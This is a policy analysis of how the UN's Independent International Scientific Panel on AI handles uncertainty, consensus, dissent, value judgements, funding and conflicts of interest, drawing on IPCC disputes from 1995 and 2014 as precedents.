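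Some social findings aren't predictions. A lawyer who concludes that a hiring system breaches discrimination law is interpreting a statute. She can say how confident she is and whether other lawyers agree, but it would be odd to tell a court that there is a 66% probability that the system is illegal. For findings like this, a confidence level with a stated reason is more useful than a probability.

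Economists can put numbers on some outcomes, as the growth survey shows, but nobody yet knows how accurate those numbers are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that the framing of a question can substantially change experts' answers.

David Budescu and colleagues tested IPCC sentences on people in 24 countries and reported in 2014 that readers took the probability terms to mean chances closer to 50% than intended. For example, they understood "very likely" as a chance well below 90%. Printing the percentage next to the word reduced the error. The UN Panel, whose readers work in many languages, would have to do at least that.

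### The UN Panel's broad consensus

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI doesn't use calibrated language. Its Preliminary Report uses "may" and "will likely" without defining either term, and it doesn't rate evidence or agreement.

The Panel describes its mandate as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements. Its report represents "a broad consensus among its members", and the disclaimer adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. The Panel doesn't say how many members had to accept a finding, which points any of them rejected, or what happened when non-specialists outvoted the members who knew a subject best.

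When the report came out, Ressa said that forty scientists from different backgrounds who have to agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the minimum we all agree on". The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that the Panel had been deliberately cautious and had included only findings with broad scientific consensus.

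Her account is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer, because if all 40 members agreed on everything in the report, nobody would need permission to disagree with parts of it. The disclaimer may only be a precaution, but a minister can't tell whether 40 members or 25 supported a given sentence.

A central estimate is also a poor summary when opinions fall into two camps. The groups in the 2023 collaboration ended with medians of 0.12% and 20%. The average of those medians is about 10%, which is far from both.

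Tucker and colleagues criticise the report for presenting a "smoothed" consensus. They argue that 40 experts from different fields and regions are bound to disagree, and that an independent panel is valuable because it can show where they do. They want the Panel to publish its threshold for consensus and how it treats minority positions, and to use calibrated language so readers can see how strong the evidence is for each side.

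The criticism that the Panel omits disagreement is right about its own members, whose disagreements appear nowhere in the text. It is less fair about outside researchers, because the Panel reports that growth forecasts differ by a factor of ten and that experts dispute whether AI interfered in recent elections.

The report smooths over disagreement most clearly on the future of AI. At the launch, Bengio told reporters that some researchers think progress has reached a plateau, though he saw no evidence for it, while others expect the trend to continue and many fear an acceleration. He said the report "really hammers" this uncertainty. Yet the chapter on AI science gives a single sequence of short-, medium- and long-term developments, ending with self-improving agents and exponential acceleration. It mentions shortages of energy and data but no scenario in which progress stalls, so a minister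 who read only that chapter wouldn't learn of the disagreement.

Tucker and colleagues also want the Panel to publish meeting summaries and records of its deliberations. These would show how members reached agreement, but could make them more guarded. Members may be reluctant to try out an unpopular argument, or withdraw one, on the record. Publishing the final positions and the reasons for them would give readers most of the benefit.

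### Dissent in the Safety Report

The Safety Report has been somewhat more open. When Ireland's representative objected to the tone of the 2024 interim version, the report recorded his dissent under his name. But he objected to the overall impression the text gave, so readers couldn't use his dissent to decide which findings to doubt.

The first full edition, in January 2025, offered a better model for recording disagreement. Its writers stated that the contributors still disagreed on several questions, large and small. They set out three views on whether people could lose control of AI within several years: that it was implausible, that it was likely, and that it was fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. A minister who read this would know that the experts disagreed, but not how many held each view, whether they came from different fields, or what evidence would change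 their minds.

Dissent is easier to record in the Safety Report than in the UN Panel's work. Government nominees comment on a text that Bengio's team controls, so a nominee can object without stopping publication. The UN Panel's members write their text themselves, so a member who dissents is criticising a document with their name on it, and will have to work with the same colleagues for the rest of a three-year term.

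### Two findings restated

If the Panel had used calibrated language, it would have had to make some of these judgements explicit. The two restatements below are illustrations, and the Panel hasn't made the ratings in them.

For the technical example, take the Panel's doubling time of four to seven months for the software tasks that agents can complete. A chart in the chapter on AI science gives the two rates more exactly. A calibrated version might read:

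> On METR's set of software tasks, the length of tasks that leading agents complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every 6.6 months until October 2024, and has doubled about every 4.6 months since (medium confidence: medium evidence, high agreement). The likelihood that the faster rate will last until the end of 2027 has not been assessed.

At the slower rate, agents take about 22 months to reach tasks ten times as long, and at the faster rate about 15. A government would want to know how likely each rate is. The Panel has no estimate and could get one only by modelling AI progress or surveying experts.

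The Panel also doesn't mention the 50% success rate, which matters to anyone who plans to rely on an agent. It gives no margin of error and doesn't say whether anyone else has measured the trend independently. The evidence is rated medium here because it comes from one organisation and one kind of work.

The economic example is the Panel's contrast between workers in the United States and Denmark. Karger and colleagues read the Danish paper differently from the Panel. According to them, Humlum and Vestergaard did find a similar early-career decline in Denmark, but it wasn't linked to whether firms had adopted generative AI. If so, the two countries are more alike than the Panel suggests, and there is more reason to doubt that AI caused the decline in either. A restatement would have to separate three claims:

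> In a large sample of US payrolls, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other occupations (high confidence). AI is one cause of this (low confidence: limited evidence, low agreement). National institutions explain why the United States and Denmark differ (not rated, because it is unclear whether the two countries differ).

The first claim describes something that has already happened, so a likelihood would add nothing to it. For the second, the Panel would need to estimate how much of the fall is due to AI, since "one cause" could mean a tenth of it or nearly all of it. The Panel would also have to say what evidence would change the rating, such as Danish data on young workers after 2024.

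The hardest missing item to settle is whose agreement counts. The Panel has many members who can judge a claim about software agents, but only Leslie Teo for labour economics. Ressa described him to reporters as an economist who had gone through much of the material with the other members. If all 40 members endorsed a finding on employment, it might be rated "high agreement" even if 39 of them relied on him. In a joint assessment, agreement should mean agreement among people who work on the question, including outsiders, and the Panel should report how many of them it asked.

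### Consensus statements and maps of rival positions

Authors who include only what they agree on can hide a dispute, even if each sentence is well calibrated. In 2007, the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out any future acceleration of ice flow in Greenland and Antarctica, because the IPCC thought the research too weak to support a number. It said so in the report, but many readers took 59 centimetres as the worst case. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *Science* that year that the IPCC, in seeking consensus, had played down the uncertainties that mattered most to policymakers.

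Ressa's "minimum we all agree on" could have the same effect. She told reporters the report was a floor, but a minister who reads only the report may take it for the Panel's full view of the danger. The rule could also exclude well-founded doubts about the danger if enough members objected to them.

A map of rival positions would set out, for each contested question, the main answers, the evidence for each, which fields their supporters come from, and what would change their minds. Bengio advises governments to choose policies that work whichever path AI takes, which they can do only if someone tells them what the possible paths are.

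Maps have drawbacks, though. A minister who dislikes a finding can pick the position that suits her and cite the Panel for it. Lobbyists can do the same, and companies have long presented settled questions in climate science as open. A map can also make a view held by three people look as strong as one held by three hundred. It also takes longer to read, which matters to officials who have time for only two pages.

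Consensus statements therefore seem better for findings about what has already happened, such as test results, employment figures and documented attacks. Experts can usually agree on these, and a united statement is harder to dismiss. Maps are better for causes and forecasts that specialists still disagree about after seeing each other's evidence. The Panel would need a rule for what to include on a map, such as requiring published evidence and support from several researchers who work on the question. That rule would admit both sides of the argument over *AI 2027* and exclude the claim that AI agents can't write working code.

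The Panel could give its members a short anonymous survey before it drafts a chapter. Experts who took the growth survey earned $100 an hour and needed about eight hours to complete it. That is too much time to ask of 40 volunteers, but they could answer five questions in an evening. Ten outside specialists in each field could answer the same five. The Panel would then publish the spread of answers by discipline so that readers could see whether the computer scientists and the economists disagree. Anonymity would let members who work for AI companies give a high estimate of a risk without having to defend it to their employers.

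## Value judgements, governments and funders

A survey of members and outside specialists can show how far they disagree about what will happen, but it can't settle disputes about what matters. Suppose a hospital's AI triage system cuts the average wait by an hour but misjudges more patients who speak a minority language. Engineers can measure both effects, but more testing won't settle whether the hospital should keep the system.

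Critics of a technical finding usually claim that it is wrong. If a company disputes how often attackers hijack its coding agent, someone can rerun the attacks. Critics of social and political findings may also call them unfair, and a government that considers a finding unfair will want it removed or reworded, however good the data are.

Even a simple count can cause this kind of trouble. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. China often negotiates at the UN alongside developing countries. Developing countries produced about a third of the models or more if assessors count China as one of them, and at most 12% if not. Both shares are correct, but readers could take the first to mean that poorer countries are catching up and the second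 to mean that they are shut out.

Choosing which harms to count is also a value judgement. Losses from fraud can be measured in dollars, but there is no obvious unit for the loss of a language that children stop using because chatbots barely understand it, so ranking harms by financial cost would leave that loss out.

### The 1995 dispute over the value of a life

The IPCC's most bitter argument about values began when economists estimated what climate change would cost. To include deaths, they used the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. If people will each pay $10 to cut their chance of dying by one in 100,000, the value of a life is $10 × 100,000, or $1 million. Poorer people can pay less, so the method gives their lives a lower value.

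The values ranged from $1.5 million in the richest countries to $100,000 in poorer ones, as the journalist Fred Pearce reported in *Global row over value of human life* (1995). The economist David Pearce led the work. A made-up case with 10,000 deaths in rich countries and 90,000 in poor ones shows how much the choice matters:

| Value of a life | Rich countries | Poor countries | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
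| $1.5 million or $100,000, by country | $15 billion | $9 billion | $24 billion |
| $380,000 for everyone (the average if a fifth of people are rich) | $3.8 billion | $34.2 billion | $38 billion |
| $1.5 million for everyone | $15 billion | $135 billion | $150 billion |

The number of deaths is the same in every row. Economists can measure what people pay to avoid risks, but they can't work out from that which row to use. The case for the first row is reasonable when a poor country is spending its own money, because its people may prefer clinics to an expensive sea wall. The case is much weaker when other countries' emissions cause the deaths, since the people at risk didn't choose the trade-off.

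The economists admitted in their documents that the calculations "reflect discrimination against the less well off", according to The Independent. A letter in the files of the Global Commons Institute (GCI), a British campaign group, called the procedures "absurd and discriminatory". At an IPCC meeting in Geneva in July 1995, the governments of India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru said the work contained errors, according to the Indian magazine Down To Earth. Delegations rejected the draft summary and asked for a single value for all lives, preferably the higher one.

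That autumn, governments agreed on a different version of the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*. It kept a section on social costs but now said there was no consensus on how to value lives or add them up across countries.

Accounts conflict on whether the underlying chapter was revised. David Pearce told New Scientist at the time that it was complete and couldn't be changed. Global Dashboard's *How much is a life worth?*, a later blog post, says that the lead authors had to redo the analysis. The published record mostly supports Pearce. The unequal valuations appeared in the full report, and the chapter's convening lead author formally dissented from the summary, which declined to endorse them, according to another blog post, *Debate over value of a statistical life* (2010).

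Global Dashboard wrongly adds that nobody has dared to touch the subject in an IPCC report since. *The Use of Average Damages*, part of the IPCC's 2001 assessment, acknowledged the controversy and discussed applying one average value to everyone. The IPCC (2007) noted that the 2001 assessment had recommended weighting by average world income, so that all people counted equally. By 2014 the IPCC had a whole chapter on such questions, *Social, Economic and Ethical Concepts and Methods* (Kolstad, Urama and colleagues, 2014), which the philosopher John Broome co-wrote. The IPCC still had to make value judgements, but it now told readers what they were.

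### The 2014 dispute over income groups

Governments approve an IPCC summary line by line and by consensus, so a single determined country can hold up a sentence. They do not approve the long chapters in this detail. Drafts from the IPCC (2014) carry a note that governments had "accepted but not approved in detail" the report on cutting emissions.

That report's summary went to governments in Berlin in April 2014. The draft had figures that grouped emissions by countries' income. They showed that upper-middle-income countries, including China, accounted for most of the recent growth in emissions, while emissions per person remained much higher in rich countries.

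Several governments, mainly those of emerging economies, objected. The 1992 climate treaty gives industrialised countries heavier duties than other countries. Readers could take a chart with four income groups as a sign that some of those other countries should now do more, and governments were already negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. The governments couldn't agree on the figures, so they removed them and related text from the summary.

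The underlying chapters and the longer technical summary kept the breakdown by income. But the drafts were supposed to be read with a list of changes that would make them consistent with the approved summary, so governments' edits can affect the chapters too.

Hardly anyone had claimed that the emissions data were wrong. The report's authors disagreed about what the episode meant. In *Science* that July, David Victor and colleagues regretted the loss of information that policymakers needed, while Navroz Dubash and colleagues stressed that any way of presenting such data has political implications. Both points seem right. The authors could have shown the same emissions under two or three groupings, which would have made it harder to accuse them of favouring one, though a government that looked bad under all of them might still have objected.

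The summary's section on international cooperation fared even worse. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the underlying chapter, wrote afterwards that governments had deleted almost three-quarters of the text. The findings were about treaties, and the officials approving them were often the ones who negotiated those agreements.

The UN Panel's members don't have to get a summary approved at such a meeting. Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University find it unclear whether governments filter the Panel's reports in some other way. According to the Panel's disclaimer, members had full discretion over the content, which partly resolves the question. The drawback is that governments haven't committed themselves to any of the findings, so they can ignore the Preliminary Report more easily than officials can later reject a sentence they helped to approve in Berlin.

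### Advice in the Preliminary Report

The Panel's main protection against political disputes is supposed to be the non-prescription rule, which forbids it to recommend a policy. Several sentences in the Preliminary Report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI come close to the line or cross it:

| Wording | Judgement it leaves out | Wording that would follow the rule |
|---|---|---|
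| "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" | How much extra safety is worth its cost | What liability rules do to companies' testing, prices and products |
| "The most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the design of systems | Why this comes before other reforms | Rules about individual posts don't change how platforms target and amplify them |
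| Agentic AI "demands action" | How much risk is acceptable, and who should act | Which failures current oversight would miss, and what each remedy would cost |
| "Guardrails are needed" to prevent accidental clinical use of general-purpose AI | Whether fewer errors justify less access for people who have no doctor | Harm from wrong answers compared with harm from no advice |
| A UN-based platform is "one promising option" for continuous dialogue | Whether including every country matters more than speed | How the UN, summits and standards bodies compare on membership, speed and cost |

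The last example is the mildest, since it mentions one option among others. The second is plainly a recommendation. By contrast, the Panel's warning about banning minors from generative AI only describes a consequence, and a government can accept that the warning is correct and still choose the ban. "Inclusion requires targeted investment" is also acceptable, because it only states what governments need to do if they want inclusion.

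These slips matter even though most readers would probably agree with the advice. A government that dislikes a recommendation can say that the Panel has exceeded its mandate and use that as an excuse to ignore the evidence in the same paragraph. The Panel could fix most of the slips by searching the text for "should", "needed" and "required" and adding the missing goal each time.

Even a carefully worded report wouldn't be neutral. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is political. He thinks the UN takes the worldwide spread of AI for granted and asks only how more countries can take part. Poorer countries that take part in this way may end up with domestic data centres that still depend on foreign chips, cloud services and models.

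McNeil also faults the Panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control over AI, but its mandate forbids this. His criticism of which options the Panel covers is stronger. The Panel mentions that a global fund for AI, proposed by the Secretary-General, may help. It could also have set out what would happen if countries delayed adoption, required suppliers to share control, or built smaller systems of their own.

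Tucker and colleagues make the related complaint that the Panel dwells on the inadequacy of largely untested legal frameworks when it could build on instruments already in use, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms. The Panel calls current instruments "insufficient", which is a judgement about how much protection people should have. It would be more useful to say which harms each law covers and which it misses.

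### Keeping values out or mapping the options

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether scientists can leave value judgements to others. Defenders of the value-free ideal say that they can and should. Richard Jeffrey argued in the 1950s that scientists only need to report how probable a hypothesis is, and whoever has to act can decide what to do. Gregor Betz argued similarly in 2013 that scientists who advise on policy can avoid value judgements by hedging their claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt.

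The usual objection is that scientists have to decide when evidence is good enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Rudner made this argument in 1953, and Heather Douglas later developed it. For example, a panel assessing whether a chatbot helps novices make a virus has to choose how much evidence it needs before it issues a warning, and the data don't determine that choice. The panel will miss more real dangers if it waits for a statistically significant result, and raise more false alarms if it warns at the first sign.

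Betz could answer that the panel should report the whole range of possible effects and let ministers pick the threshold. This works well for one finding. But an assessment has hundreds, and whoever chooses the 20 or so that go in the summary has to judge what matters to readers, even if every sentence is hedged.

In *Cartography of pathways* (2015), Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch propose that assessors map several policy routes, with the values behind each, the likely side effects and the main uncertainties. Politicians and the public can then revise their goals and ask for a better map. Edenhofer is an economist who had co-chaired the IPCC working group whose summary governments cut in Berlin, and Kowarsch is a philosopher. They don't think experts should choose policies. They also object to having politicians set the goals and experts find the means, because learning about the means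 can change people's minds about the goals. For example, someone who supports growing crops for fuel to protect the climate may reconsider after seeing what it does to food prices.

For companion chatbots and children, a map might compare a ban, compulsory age checks, and legal duties on companies to design safer products. A ban would reduce the risks most but would also remove some of the benefits. Age checks would require adults to prove their age too, which could mean handing over identity documents. Design duties would keep access open, but regulators would have to rely on safety tests that the Panel considers underdeveloped. A minister who set out only to protect children might find she also cares about adults' privacy.

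Whoever maps the policy options decides which ones to include, and comparing them takes evidence that the Panel says is thin. Still, mapping seems the better approach for questions like those of 1995 and 2014, which were disputes about values that more careful measurement would not have settled. For findings about what has already happened, such as how many people lost their jobs, trying to keep values out is still good practice.

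### The vote and the American objection

The UN Panel faced political opposition before it had written anything. The United States did not request a vote when the General Assembly adopted the Panel's founding resolution in August 2025. At the same meeting, the United States requested a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

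By February 2026 the United States had hardened its position. It requested a recorded vote on the body's members and lost by 117 to 2. Its allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The tally does not include 72 of the UN's 193 member states.

The American objection went well beyond the names. The Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the US diplomat Lauren Lovelace calling the Panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and reports her saying that AI governance is not for the UN to dictate. She also said the United States would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. According to the United Nations, the US also argued that AI will determine economic and strategic competition this century.

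Part of this criticism is mistaken, since the Panel can't regulate anything or require a government to act. But the fear of indirect influence has some basis. The Panel reports to a yearly dialogue on AI governance, and some of its sentences read like advice. Its findings could well end up in other countries' laws, as the IPCC's have.

Other governments that voted in favour also made requests about the content. China's representative urged the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue", and Iran's wanted developing countries to be heard. Of the three requests, only the United Kingdom's would help a reader judge the report. The UK asked members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures.

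### Rules, secretariat and donors

The UN General Assembly gave the members some protection by requiring them to serve in a personal capacity and to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, both when nominated and while serving. As UN "experts on mission", they have also promised not to seek or accept instructions about their work from any government or other source.

The resolution doesn't specify who checks the disclosures, whether the public can see them, or when a member has to stay out of a discussion. According to Oweke, it lacks procedural rules because governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The lack of rules matters most for the members employed by technology companies, but a member who advises a ministry or runs a national AI programme may also have divided loyalties.

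It is also unclear who sets the agenda. In the Preliminary Report, the Panel says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Governments also help choose the questions at the IPCC, which is less intrusive than editing the answers. But the choice of questions can determine which harms get counted, so the Panel should publish the requests it receives and its reasons for accepting or refusing them.

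The secretariat is a more practical weakness. Oweke recounts that governments didn't want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run it and preferred to draw on several UN agencies, so the resolution asked for support from across the UN system. The office ended up running it anyway. Its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, is listed as coordinator, and its staff also handle the Panel's fundraising and communications.

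Nothing in the public record suggests that the office has changed a finding. But it has an interest in the UN playing a large part in AI policy, and the Preliminary Report favourably describes a UN platform for dialogue and the Secretary-General's proposed fund. Readers cannot tell whether those passages came from the members. Keeping records of who drafted such passages would protect the office as well as the Panel.

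The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has little money because the resolution required the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and encouraged voluntary donations. The Panel names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation that grew out of the fortune of eBay's founder. The secretariat says the Panel could not have done its work without them.

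Tucker and colleagues point out that the report doesn't give the amounts, the conditions or the split between cash and in-kind support. They also find it awkward that a panel which warns about concentrated power depends on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) is less critical of this dependence. It says rich countries have a greater responsibility to pay, provided that their support brings shared ownership and doesn't just advance their own agendas.

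Both views are compatible with publishing the details. For example, in 2015 Omidyar Network invested in Rappler, the news site run by co-chair Maria Ressa, and it gave up its stake in 2018. The link is old and public, and there is no sign that it affected the report, but readers shouldn't have to find it themselves. Tech Policy Press, which published the Umeå researchers' article, has also received Omidyar money and discloses this in a note below the text.

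The Umeå researchers want the Panel to publish full declarations of interest for every member and to disclose the amounts and conditions of all funding. A standing committee would handle conflicts of interest, apply rules on when members must withdraw, and consider the balance of each writing team. Donations would go into a pooled or ring-fenced fund so that no government's money pays for a particular output. The researchers also want a firewall between the secretariat and the scientific work.

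They compare three existing systems. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable public database of individual declarations, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a committee that reviews confidential forms. They prefer the most open of these, which seems right for a panel with four members from large technology companies. Public forms might put off a few candidates, but with 2,600 applicants for 40 seats, the UN would still have plenty to choose from.

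A pooled fund would help less than the other proposals, because if three governments provide most of the money, they can still threaten to leave. Paying for the Panel from the UN's regular budget would make it less dependent on donors, but budget negotiations would give governments that oppose the Panel another way to weaken it. A published list of many small donors, each giving at most perhaps a fifth of the money, may be the best compromise.

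It isn't clear whether the Panel has answered these proposals. The closest thing to an answer is the page on scientific independence in the Preliminary Report, which appeared a week before the criticism. That page describes the members' promise not to take instructions but doesn't mention recusal, amounts or a firewall.

### The exclusion of military AI

Governments also excluded military AI from the Panel's work, and they tightened this limit as they negotiated. The second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) mentioned the non-military domain only when it described an earlier agreement. In the third draft, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. The fourth draft, dated 17 July 2025, extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the final text kept that wording.

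Governments may have agreed to the Panel only because it excludes military uses, since few want outsiders assessing their weapons. But the same AI system can have both civilian and military uses. An agent that finds flaws in hospital software can also find them in an enemy's power grid, and the Panel is allowed to describe only the first use.

A reader who doesn't know about the exclusion could mistake the omission for reassurance. The Panel explains the exclusion in a short section near the end of the report. A sentence in the security chapter would reach more of the people who need the explanation, especially officials who compare cyber risks and might otherwise assume the list is complete.

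### Whether distrust spreads to technical findings

One argument for having separate bodies assess frontier AI and its effects on society is that governments that quarrel over a chapter on democracy might also stop believing the chapter on cyberattacks. No study appears to have tested this for the UN Panel, the IPCC or any similar assessment body, so the evidence has to come from experiments on other kinds of scientific communication.

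The closest evidence is probably a 2023 study by Floyd Zhang. He surveyed about 4,000 Americans, showed some of them the journal *Nature*'s 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden for US president, and then asked how much they trusted the journal. Trump supporters who saw the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less than those who didn't, and were less likely to request its articles on COVID-19.

John Kotcher and colleagues found a milder effect in 2017. They showed 1,235 Americans posts by a fictional climate scientist, some of which advocated action on climate change. The scientist's credibility suffered only when he recommended building more nuclear power plants. This fits the non-prescription rule fairly well, because expressing general concern didn't hurt his credibility but recommending one specific policy did.

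Neither experiment is strong evidence about ministers, who have advisers and may need the evidence whatever they think of its authors. Endorsing a candidate is also far more partisan than writing a chapter on jobs. The 1995 dispute is slightly more direct evidence. The IPCC's physical scientists published their findings in a separate volume, and governments went on to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol two years later. Critics attacked that volume too, but over how its authors had edited a chapter on the causes of warming, not over the value of a life. Publishing separate volumes may have limited the damage, though one case can't establish that.

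Removing the political chapters would probably not have won over the United States, which objected to the Panel's existence before any chapters were written. Removing them might matter more to governments that support the Panel but dislike particular findings. The Panel could test this at little expense by giving some officials only the security chapter and others both the security and democracy chapters, then asking both groups how much they trust the findings on cyberattacks.
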